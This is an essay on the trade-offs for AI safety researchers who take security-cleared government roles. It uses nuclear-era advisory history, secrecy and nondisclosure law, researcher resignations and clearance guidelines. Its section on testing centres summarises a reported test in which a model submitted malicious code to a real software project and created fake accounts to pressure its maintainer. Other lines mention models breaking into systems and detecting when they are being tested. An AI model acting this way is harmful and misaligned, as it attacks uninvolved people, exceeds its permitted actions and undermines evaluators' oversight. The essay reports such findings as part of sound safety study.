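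After the Soviet test in 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build "the Super", a bomb that would get most of its energy from fusing hydrogen. Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met over the last weekend of October to consider the proposal. They heard from the military's most senior officer, an intelligence official and outside physicists. In its report, the committee estimated a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test would prove that a design worked. It saw no limit to how powerful a working bomb could be.

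No committee member supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge, and pointed out that the United States could probably detect a rival's test without inspectors. The committee also wanted the country to produce more nuclear material and more battlefield atomic weapons, so its members did not oppose nuclear arms in general. They asked the government to declassify enough about the hydrogen bomb for a public statement.

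The commissioners split three to two against going ahead, with their chairman, David Lilienthal, in the majority. In their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), all five agreed that public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, that the Russians knew the main ideas, and that discussing the general principles would give away no secrets. By their own account, then, the government had little military reason to hide the question from the public.

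Truman wanted to decide before a public debate began. The advisers accepted an order to keep their recommendations secret and did no lobbying. According to Bundy, supporters of the hydrogen bomb were much more active. Strauss worked through one of the president's closest aides, Senator Brien McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff got a paper to him through the defence secretary. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss acknowledged that the hydrogen bomb would be a weapon of mass destruction but pointed out that the atomic bomb had been one too. Rabi, one of the advisers, later regretted that his side had left the lobbying to its opponents.

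By 19 January 1950, Truman had told his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, that the military's argument made sense. On 31 January he met the committee he had asked to advise him: Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary. He asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and when the committee said yes, he decided to go ahead. The meeting took seven minutes, and he had not read the supporting analysis.

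The public learned very little about the reasons. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that he had told the commission to continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, he asked that no further official information about the project be released without his approval. The committee's report remained secret until 1974. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the weapons laboratories, then concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's members had been largely right. He argued that even if the United States had waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, it would have had time to catch up, and its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

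Secrecy was only one reason the advisers lost. Bundy thought fear of the Soviet Union, after the Berlin blockade and the communist victory in China, mattered more, and he believed Truman chose correctly on the evidence he had. The advice was also weak because it assumed Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and to James Conant, another committee member, but could not understand why they expected this. They were experts on bombs rather than Soviet politics, and neither ever gave him a good reason.

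Bundy's main regret was that nobody proposed to Truman a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which each side could have checked from a distance. Nobody did, but parts of the idea were on paper. In its memorandum, the commission told Truman in one sentence that two advisers would renounce the bomb only if the Soviet Union did too, and elsewhere that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. Commissioner Gordon Dean proposed a secret approach to Moscow before going ahead. Only a handful of people could read these documents, and none of them put the parts together. Secret debates may often lose ideas this way, since they exclude outsiders who might have improved a half-finished proposal.

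Officials inside the debate lacked information as well. George Kennan was the State Department's chief policy planner and advised Acheson on the bomb, yet he never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime science effort, tried in 1952 to get the first hydrogen bomb test postponed to leave time to seek a ban. He kept to the rules and argued only in private. He reached Acheson, who thought the programme had too much momentum to stop, but Truman never heard the argument.

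### The censoring of Hans Bethe

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, made his objections public after Truman announced the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. He and eleven other physicists called for a promise not to use the bomb first. He also wrote an article for *Scientific American* asking the country to reconsider building it.

The Atomic Energy Commission saw a draft of Bethe's Scientific American article because he had shown it to colleagues. The commission told the magazine not to publish, but the presses were already running. The historian Alfred McCoy recounted in the magazine in 2020 that the commission at first refused to name the passages it objected to, saying that even this could harm national security. It later agreed to publication with some deletions. Security officers had 3,000 printed copies burned after one of the magazine's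 founders suggested, apparently as a dark joke, that shredding might not be safe enough. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* calls this a raid, but McCoy describes something closer to a tense negotiation.

The cuts removed four technical paragraphs. The magazine's editor, Gerard Piel, said that some of the deleted information had already appeared in print, according to Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). Around the same time, the commission ordered its scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb. It soon withdrew the order's wording, which might have implied that it approved of other statements, but apparently kept the order in force. The commission's scientists were therefore less free to discuss public facts than physicists outside it.

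Bethe's moral and political argument survived the censorship. *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) also appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by Manhattan Project veterans. Piel told the *New York Times* about the burning, partly to protect his small magazine from accusations of leaking secrets, and the story made the front page. The censorship probably brought Bethe more readers.

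Bethe's article had no visible effect on policy, partly because he was arguing against an out-of-date decision. Truman had secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March, before the April issue appeared. Bethe later worked on the hydrogen bomb, after the Korean War began, and kept his clearance. Prepublication review rules now give the government a more routine way to check such writing in advance.

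### Oppenheimer's loss of clearance

By 1953, Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee but still worked as a government consultant. That December, the commission suspended his clearance. Its letter of charges covered his past ties to communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols, the officer who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves, sent the letter as the commission's general manager.

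Most of the facts about Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives were old. The government had known many of them in 1943, when it put him in charge of Los Alamos, and the Atomic Energy Commission had cleared him again in 1947. Since then, the political climate had changed and he had offended more people in power. The air force, for example, disliked his support for air defence and battlefield weapons, which competed with its bombers for money and nuclear material.

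A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but two of its three members recommended against restoring his clearance. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, they held his advice against him, concluding that opposition from him and others had delayed the hydrogen bomb and affected national security, whatever his motives. Gray wrote that an adviser in this field should sincerely believe that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. Bundy noted that President Eisenhower would have failed that test.

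The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire. The majority based its decision on his associations and on what it called defects of character, not on the hydrogen bomb. One of the four, Thomas Murray, wrote in an opinion published with the decision that moral opposition to government policy "need not make a man a security risk" (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The dissenter, Henry Smyth, had also opposed the Super in 1949. He agreed with the board about Oppenheimer's discretion and complained in his dissent that powerful personal enemies had helped to build the case (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

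In the Atomic Energy Commission's decision, the majority insisted that the hearing was just, noting that Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could question every witness. But his lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in 2022 the Energy Department, the commission's successor, cancelled the decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own rules.

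Oppenheimer's case shows that good conduct does not always protect an adviser. He had kept the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb secret and had not campaigned against the bomb in public, but his opponents still used his confidential advice as evidence against him. He kept his academic post in Princeton and could still speak about unclassified subjects, but he never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. Critics saw something similar in some of the clearance revocations of 2025.

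### Richard Garwin's public opposition

Bethe published in *Scientific American* again in March 1968, with much more success. His co-author was Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked out the design of the first full-scale hydrogen device at 23. Both men had clearances and had spent years advising the government on strategic weapons, including through the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who reported to the White House.

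Bethe and Garwin argued against Sentinel, a planned defence against Chinese missiles. They explained how an attacker could fool it cheaply, for instance by releasing lightweight decoys or clouds of fine wire that would hide a warhead from radar. An attacker could also blind the radar for a while by setting off a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. Both men knew a lot about this from secret work, but they built their case from physics and public information, so any competent reader could check it.

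President Johnson had already heard similar doubts in private. In January 1967, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought the current and former White House science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs to meet him. They told Johnson that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work and that he should not build one. McNamara announced the Sentinel missile defence system eight months later. The secret advice may have helped keep the system small and designed against a Chinese attack, but it didn't stop the project.

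The public argument caused the government more trouble. Scientists spoke at meetings near the planned sites, where many residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos, and it survived in the Senate that summer only because the vice president broke a tie. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences. The cost and the Vietnam War had also made Congress less willing to trust the Pentagon, so one magazine article can't explain all of this. But Congress now had a technical case against the system from people the Pentagon could not easily call ignorant.

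Garwin's second public fight was about the supersonic transport, a government-funded passenger aircraft. In 1969 he led a panel that reviewed the project for the White House and recommended ending federal support. Nixon went ahead with the project, and the administration kept the report confidential. When Congress asked Garwin to testify in 1970, he opposed the aircraft as an individual expert, using public information and not disclosing what the panel had written. Congress cut off funding in March 1971. The administration released the report that August, after opponents of the aircraft sued for it.

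Garwin's public opposition did not end his career, and he went on advising the government for decades. Nixon abolished the advisory committee in 1973, however, and many scientists believed he did so partly because of how its members had opposed him on the aircraft and on missile defence. Garwin's testimony helped to stop a bad project, but if they were right, it may also have led to other scientists losing their access to the president.

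### Advice from inside and outside

Physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel compared these ways of influencing policy in their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. Besides the aircraft and missile defence, they studied disputes such as those over pesticides and nuclear reactor safety. They found that officials could often ignore confidential advice with little consequence. Worse, officials could tell Congress that distinguished scientists had reviewed a project without revealing that they had opposed it. An adviser who stayed silent might then lend credibility to a policy they thought was wrong.

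In the cases Primack and von Hippel described, scientists tended to have more effect when they took their evidence to the press and to people who could block a decision, such as members of Congress or judges. Primack and von Hippel still wanted scientists to advise the government, but they wanted more of the advice to be public and more scientists to be willing to work for citizens' groups and legislators. Insiders learned about plans earlier and saw better data, while outsiders could choose their own questions and protest publicly when officials ignored them. Garwin was useful to Congress largely because he had been both an insider and an outsider.

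The comparison favours outside advice partly because that advice concerned subjects that could be judged without secret information. Anyone could estimate the noise and running costs of a supersonic aircraft, and a physicist without access to secrets could follow the argument about decoys. Scientists outside the government in 1949 could not have judged the prospects of the Super nearly as well. Similarly, an AI researcher can often demonstrate a public model's flaws openly, but cannot lawfully show anyone secret intelligence about stolen weights.

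### How secrecy can change an adviser

Daniel Ellsberg thought secret information could make an adviser worse at the job. He was a RAND analyst who had worked in the Pentagon, and he later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In late 1968, he gave a warning to Henry Kissinger, who was soon to become Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg reconstructed the warning in his memoir *Secrets*, and Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints part of it.

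Kissinger was about to receive perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances. Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first feel excited, then foolish for having written about the subjects they covered without the secret information. Soon he would forget that he had ever lacked it and start to think everyone else was a fool. It might take him two or three years to notice that the information was often incomplete or wrong.

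Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would find it hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances, because he would keep wondering whether they would give the same advice if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said this was so tiring that people eventually stopped listening, and that he had seen it happen to his bosses, his colleagues and himself. A cleared person also has to hide what they know, so when they talk to outsiders, they end up managing what those people believe. Ellsberg said Kissinger might become "something like a moron", unable to learn even from people with far more experience.

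This is one man's recollection, published more than thirty years after the conversation. A review in The Nation, *Who Will Tell the People?*, also questioned how well Ellsberg understood his relations with other people. Secret information sometimes shows that an outsider is wrong, and ignoring the outsider is then sensible. But the process Ellsberg described is believable, and it could be especially damaging in AI policy, where many of the most knowledgeable people work at companies and have no clearance.

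James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, described a different danger, which doesn't depend on secrets. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) argued that the government had tamed its internal critics by making them comfortable. George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, became the accepted opponent of the Vietnam War. His colleagues asked him to speak from time to time and then carried on as before. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues feel that they had listened. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his White House boss called him his favourite dove.

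Thomson also described what he called the "effectiveness trap". An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and someone who objects too often may lose it. So the official stays quiet on today's issue to keep influence over a later one, but the same reasoning applies when that issue comes up. The trap also discourages officials from resigning, because once they leave they can no longer prevent even a few bad decisions. Thomson thought senior people with secure reputations were just as likely to fall into it as junior ones.

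A clearance could make the trap worse in two ways. Officials who resign may still be unable to show the public the evidence for their objections, which makes resigning less useful. Officials also can't discuss the details of their compromises with friends outside government, so those friends can't tell them whether the compromises still make sense. A former OpenAI employee who read Thomson's account in an online discussion said that what it described was also happening at the company. They were known there as outspoken, but often held back points that seemed true and important for fear of losing credibility. They had the impression that many colleagues felt this pressure more strongly, though they found it hard to say how large the effect was. They added that Ellsberg's problem might also appear at the company if it became more secretive.

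A researcher who turns down a cleared role to stay at an AI company may therefore face much the same pressure there. They can partly guard against it by deciding in advance what would make them object openly or leave, and telling a trusted friend. Thomson's officials rarely seem to have set such a limit, so each new escalation looked like another small compromise.

### How far the cases can be trusted

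These cases overrepresent advisers whose advice was rejected. Historians write about the hydrogen bomb because the stakes were enormous and the advisers lost, while few people study the many times an agency took sound technical advice and nothing went wrong. The General Advisory Committee had a strong record before October 1949. Eisenhower's scientists also influenced arms control. In 1958, a secret panel under Bethe told the president that a monitoring system could detect most nuclear tests, and he soon proposed technical talks with the Soviet Union. Those talks were an early step towards the partial test ban of 1963.

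Strauss and the Joint Chiefs, who won the 1950 debate over the hydrogen bomb, also had secret access and used it well. The decision therefore suggests that access helps most when an adviser has allies near the president and offers something the president already wants, not that access is worthless. AI safety researchers will often ask for delay or restraint, which puts them closer to Oppenheimer's position than to Strauss's. A researcher who helps the government find dangerous software flaws may have an easier time, because officials already want that work.

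Nobody knows what would have happened without the insiders who lost their arguments. Thomson conceded that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. The Gray board's members were hardly neutral, but they believed that Oppenheimer had delayed the hydrogen bomb, which would count as influence. Going public might not have worked either. In 1949 McMahon was already hinting to the White House that Congress would react badly if Truman refused to build the bomb, so an open debate could easily have strengthened the bomb's supporters.

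Secret government work also gave several of these people a stronger public voice later. Manhattan Project scientists lobbied Congress after the war for civilian control of atomic energy, and largely got it in a 1946 law. Members of Congress listened to them because they had built the bomb. Bethe, Garwin and York were more persuasive critics of weapons programmes because they had worked on weapons themselves.

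Secret work gave some scientists more authority in public debate, but they could use it only once the relevant facts were public. The scientists who lobbied in 1946 could speak because Hiroshima had revealed the bomb's existence, and Garwin could testify because the facts about the aircraft were public. Szilard's signatories had the same expertise in July 1945, when it might have mattered most, but could not use it in public. An AI researcher who takes a cleared role in order to speak with more authority afterwards is betting that the important decisions will still be open when they can speak.

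## What a cleared researcher may still say in public

A researcher with a security clearance can still publish opinions about AI, including the opinion that it might kill everyone. The law prohibits disclosing classified facts but mostly does not restrict opinions. Employers restrict much more speech than the law does, including speech by uncleared staff. Many people also keep quiet about things they are free to say because they expect to lose work for saying them. A researcher who wants to publicly state views and evidence about AI under their own name should therefore consider the employer as carefully as the clearance.

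### What the law forbids

Standard Form 312, the agreement that new clearance holders sign, is a lifelong promise not to give classified information to anyone without authority to have it. It covers information, not whole subjects, so a cleared tester at the NSA could still argue in public that governments should require outside tests of any model that can find serious flaws in banking software. The tester could not reveal that, in a classified test in August, an unreleased model broke into a copy of a bank's payment system within an hour. This restriction would apply even if a newspaper had printed the result, because a leak does not declassify anything and a cleared person who repeats it may confirm it. Someone who breaks the agreement can lose the clearance and the job, and in serious cases may go to prison.

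People with SCI access sign a further agreement to submit writing that touches on their secret work for prepublication review. That duty continues after they leave, and it can apply to talks and blog posts as well as books. Reviewers should remove only classified material, however critical the rest is. The main drawback is usually delay, which matters in a field where an argument about a new model can be out of date within weeks. Skipping review is risky even if the text contains no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not argue that the book contained classified information.

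### What an employer forbids

Much of what a government researcher learns is unclassified, but federal ethics rules still bar staff from disclosing nonpublic information without permission. The First Amendment gives federal employees some protection when they speak as private citizens about public issues, though courts weigh their interest in speaking against the agency's interest in doing its work. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the amendment does not protect them from discipline for what they write as part of the job. A researcher may therefore be able to tell a newspaper that AI companies are moving too fast, but would need the agency's permission to release the nonpublic test results behind that opinion.

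In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the civil service, proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement that goes well beyond classified information. The notice, OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), defines the information covered as "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including internal agency operations, procurement, and "pre-decisional or deliberative material". Agencies that chose to use the form would ask new and existing staff to sign it, and the signed copy would go into the personnel file that follows them between agencies. OPM said in a separate announcement that agencies could also use the form for contractors with routine access to sensitive systems or protected information, so it might reach AI researchers outside the civil service.

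OPM justified the form mainly by pointing to leaks. Some were plainly dangerous, such as advance word of the American raid on Venezuela and the personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees. But officials already had a duty to protect military secrets and personal data. The form might well make more difference to the milder leaks OPM complained about, which were of draft personnel rules and agencies' comments on them. The leaks about the White House's framework for testing AI models were also of this milder kind.

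OPM says the agreement would create no new restrictions on speech and would preserve the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. But in a joint comment published by Protect Democracy (2026), a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, several organisations argued that it would go well beyond existing duties, especially when combined with OPM's new rule on who is fit for federal employment. That rule, since finalised, adds refusal to sign a required nondisclosure agreement to the conduct that can support removing an employee, according to FedManager's *New OPM Rule Makes It Easier to Remove Federal Employees*. Daniels (2026) reported in *Trump administration proposes governmentwide NDAs* that former staff would also need written permission from an agency official to discuss information the administration considers confidential.

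Accounts differ on how long the agreement would last. FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* gives the term as the length of employment plus five years. Forty-four House members called it indefinite, according to *Krishnamoorthi, Landsman Lead 44-Member Effort Opposing Trump Administration Proposal Requiring Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), from Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi's office. For an AI researcher, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because five years is longer than the time between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2026.

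The definition is also hard to apply. It ends with the phrase "should not be disclosed under applicable law", which might limit the whole definition to material the law already protects, or may apply only to the last item in the list. In a letter published by Sen. Van Hollen's office (2026), senators warned that employees might not be able to tell what the form covers. Suppose a tester wants to mention in a talk that her office had argued for a longer review of new models. She would be describing an internal deliberation, so she would probably have to ask permission or leave it out.

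The proposal met a lot of opposition. OPM received more than 30,000 comments (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). In November, two House Democrats introduced a bill to bar the administration from spending money on finalising or bringing in the agreement (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*). By early December the administration was retreating from the plan, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Backtracks On Federal Workers Signing NDAs* (2026). That could mean dropping the form or only narrowing it. Either way, the rule on fitness for employment is final, so an agency that requires its own agreement could perhaps still try to remove someone who refuses to sign it.

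Anyone considering a job at the NSA has good reason to read its nondisclosure agreements carefully. A watchdog found that the agreements did not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency routinely failed to teach staff their rights to report wrongdoing, according to Wagner (2026), in *Watchdog*. Those rights matter more in a cleared job because an official who finds something alarming in a classified test can lawfully report it only through internal channels or to Congress, not to the press.

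### Two testing centres with different habits

An employer can change what researchers publish without changing their clearances, as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre shows. The centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, including a critical evaluation in 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reports stopped suddenly in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

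A researcher who joined the centre because it published its work has lost that benefit, although the work is no more classified than before. They can perhaps still express opinions in private life, but a government tester's opinion is much more useful when backed by test results, which the centre now keeps internal.

Britain's AI Security Institute continues to publish. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, released in October 2026, describes in detail a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on during the test, so readers could fault its precautions as well as the model. Its researchers also reran the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Other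 laboratories can use this finding when designing their own tests.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to civil servants whether or not they hold a clearance, so it binds even those of the institute's staff who needed only light vetting. Most civil servants commit a crime only if they disclose official information in certain categories, such as defence or international relations, and the disclosure does damage. For intelligence staff, any unauthorised disclosure about their work is a crime. Neither group can argue in its defence that the public needed to know. Civil service rules also require staff to get permission before publishing anything that draws on their official work, and to stay politically impartial. Agreements with companies that lend the institute unreleased models may limit publication further.

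British testers have therefore gained a public voice mainly through the institute, in papers and reports that it approves. Someone there who thought the government's whole AI policy was reckless would find it little easier to say so than an American counterpart would. Ministers could also end the institute's openness about as quickly as the American reports stopped.

### Why people who could speak stay silent

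Julia Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff until the White House fired her in April 2025. In *The Censorship Machine*, Curlee (2026) compared the thousands of national security staff the Trump administration drove out with the handful who spoke about it under their own names. Her essay is harshly critical of the president, yet it passed prepublication review at the CIA, where she says reviewers remove only classified information. She concluded that most censorship happens earlier, when former officials decide not to write.

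Curlee argued that officials who object to a policy used to have three reasonable choices, and that all three had become risky. One was to stay and argue from within, but the administration has fired people publicly, including about 100 intelligence officers over messages in an NSA group chat. The board that hears appeals from federal workers received more than 20,000 cases in fiscal year 2025, four times the usual number. The administration has also created a category for policy-influencing jobs, an estimated 50,000 in all, whose holders lose most of their protection against dismissal. The president moved the first 8,000 or so jobs into it in June 2026, nearly all of them senior.

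Leaving for a private company is not much safer. Many Washington employers depend on federal contracts, and most national security jobs outside government require a clearance, which the administration has withdrawn from some critics by name. Curlee applied for jobs for nine months without getting an interview. The chief executive of SAIC, a large contractor, acknowledged fearing that the White House would penalize the company for hiring former senior officials. Many think tanks and charities have less money than before, and some worry about official investigations. Curlee conceded that almost none of the threats against these groups had led to action, and that no group had lost its tax exemption.

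Curlee discussed the essay on a podcast from Lawfare, the national security site that published it. She said she knew of nobody else who had left the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency or the DNI's office during Trump's second term and had spoken publicly about the experience. Michael Feinberg, a former FBI agent, could think of four people from the FBI, besides himself, who had given interviews about their own cases. A few others had spoken in election campaigns or joined group statements. Feinberg said that most of the senior executives forced out of the FBI now worked for large companies that had told them not to talk, or strongly hinted that they shouldn't.

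Some former officials stay silent for more ordinary reasons. Feinberg said many retired agents had never dealt with the press and wouldn't know how to start. Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor-in-chief, had tried to help some former officials tell their stories and found that they often didn't realise which parts of their knowledge would matter to the public. They tended to talk about how badly the government had treated them, when the policy they had worked on was the more important story.

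Curlee's counts are informal, and she holds a Lawfare fellowship for dismissed officials, a remedy the essay recommends. Some who stay silent may agree with the administration or have little to add. Others talk to journalists anonymously, as two former officials did about the pressure on CAISSI. Still, the job market she describes is real enough, and a cleared researcher with a family and a mortgage would be sensible to consider it.

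AI researchers may find it easier than CIA analysts to leave cleared work. A machine learning expert who leaves the NSA can apply to universities or to AI companies, where most technical jobs need no clearance. The companies want government contracts, which they can lose under the June memorandum, so they might hesitate to hire someone who had just attacked the administration in public. That person would probably still find a job at an AI company more easily than at a defence contractor.

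### What Jacob Coxon's resignation achieved

A researcher weighing these limits needs some idea of the value of speaking publicly. The best-known recent example comes from a company. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which was based on an interview with him, reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, which means that far fewer people will have read it.

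Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

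A cleared official could have published almost all of Coxon's case after a review, because it contained opinions and facts that were already public. Most of it rested on general claims, such as that models can now detect when someone is testing them. Coxon did not reveal a scandal. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He was not especially senior, with about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together and only four months at Anthropic. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is some evidence that he was sincere, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

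It is much harder to say how much effect Coxon himself had. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post, but also that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. People were probably already worried after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Sanders had called for AI regulation before, so the post didn't convert him. Trump's voluntary safety pact with six companies followed three weeks later, but the timing doesn't show whether it would have happened anyway.

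Coxon's case, with its 115 million views, is also a poor guide to what the next researcher should expect from resigning. In February 2026 another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, quit with a warning that the "world is in peril", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). Sharma's complaint, that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, was arguably more specific than Coxon's. Several others have left leading companies with similar warnings. A tenth or thirtieth resignation may get less notice than the first few, unless the person has something new to report.

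The case also can't show that Coxon did more good by leaving than he would have done by staying, and four months is too short to tell what he might have achieved inside. But after September 2026 it is hard to believe that a single researcher's public statement makes no difference, even if a result like Coxon's is rare. This makes the argument that researchers lose nothing by giving up the right to make such statements for cleared work look weaker.

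### Whether insiders should take public positions

AI safety researchers had argued about public statements well before Coxon resigned. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field long preferred private access to executives and policymakers over broad public engagement, and argues that politicians respond to what they think voters want. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Bagiński and Buteau, argues that many people who joined AI companies to make them safer privately think the race to build superintelligence is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. It argues that they should say so in public.

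Staff at several companies disagreed with one another in the online discussion under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. One person who worked on capabilities at Anthropic was about 70 per cent confident that a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and said that expressing such views inside the company had done them little harm. Someone at OpenAI opposed a ban but thought employees should feel free to argue for one.

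A safety researcher at Google DeepMind made the most detailed case for restraint. They thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that alignment might be solvable without one, so they would be partly insincere if they publicly demanded a ban. They also expected a statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce their influence. They thought a well-argued internal memo would probably do more to change a company's culture than a public statement. They doubted that even 50 employees, out of thousands, would ever back a strong public position. They also asked critics to consider that researchers might be silent because they disagree with the critics, not because they have been corrupted.

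Their main opponent, who had written a book in favour of a global ban, replied that policymakers watch people at AI companies for signs of whether the danger is real. If those people sound calm in public, officials may conclude that nothing is badly wrong. The opponent had heard this from several elected officials. On this view, a researcher who hides their opinion to keep influence may help make their preferred policy politically impossible. The opponent thought that as few as a dozen respected people at one company could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually the company's leaders, to speak up.

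Much of the disagreement is about facts that neither side could prove. The DeepMind researcher didn't think a few more voices would matter when famous scientists had already given the same warnings, and asked to hear more about the elected officials. The response to Coxon gives the opponent some support, since he was a relatively unknown employee and got a senator's attention within a day. It is weaker evidence about the risks of speaking out while staying in the job, because he had already left. Hubinger's reply is closer to that situation, but he is one well-known researcher at a company with a fairly open culture and may not be typical.

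The two also disagreed about media rules. The DeepMind researcher said that large companies tend to let staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust those staff not to cause embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often want the right to edit a recording. Someone who caused trouble would probably lose that permission first, and would risk dismissal only if they continued after the company told them to stop. The researcher thought this was normal for a big company and worth accepting. The opponent thought that if a company punished staff for briefly saying they wished everyone would stop, it was using their reputation to reassure the public, and those staff should consider resigning and giving that as the reason.

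A cleared government researcher has fewer ways to compromise between these positions. A company researcher who writes an internal memo can later describe its general argument in public, as far as the employment contract allows. An official whose memo rests on classified test results may never be able to describe its contents, and outsiders can't judge whether writing it achieved more than a public statement would have. That makes it easier to fall into Thomson's effectiveness trap.

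The DeepMind researcher's argument for working quietly still has some force in government, especially in a small office where the person who decides will read the memo. It is weakest for a researcher whose main contribution would be to tell the public something it doesn't know. Such a person could publish their views before applying for a cleared job, since a later employer can't withdraw an article that people have already read, though the investigators who decide on the clearance may read it too.

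## How investigators treat AI risk writing and community ties

An investigator may read an applicant's article about AI killing everyone, but it should not count against the applicant. None of the 13 American guidelines for clearance decisions lists a lawful opinion about AI as a concern. The guidelines do cover close friends abroad, drug use and arrests, and an AI safety researcher may well have one of these to report. Current use of illegal drugs means automatic refusal, but past use, an arrest or a friend abroad does not. Adjudicators tend to be harder on applicants who hide such facts than on those who report them.

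### The test that adjudicators apply

The guidelines for clearance decisions are in SEAD 4, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is also the Security Executive Agent, so he sets the rules for clearances as well as jointly leading Trump's AI task force. The Department of Energy applies the same guidelines to its own access decisions.

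An adjudicator may approve someone only if granting a clearance is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, even if that means rejecting the applicant.

Each guideline describes a concern, then lists facts that could raise it and facts that could ease it. The adjudicator weighs these against everything else in the file, good and bad, which the government calls the "whole-person concept". They consider how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, why they did it, whether they have changed, and whether someone could use it to put pressure on them. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and several small ones can together lead to a finding of poor judgement.

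Much depends on the adjudicator. SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but not political opinion. An adjudicator who found an applicant's views on AI absurd would have no guideline to cite against the views themselves, but might be quicker to see bad judgement in the rest of the file. The guideline on psychological conditions mentions "paranoid" and "bizarre" behaviour, which a hostile reader could try to stretch to cover someone who expects AI to end the world. That would misuse the guideline, which is about behaviour that makes a person unreliable, and adjudicators are supposed to consult a mental health professional before relying on it.

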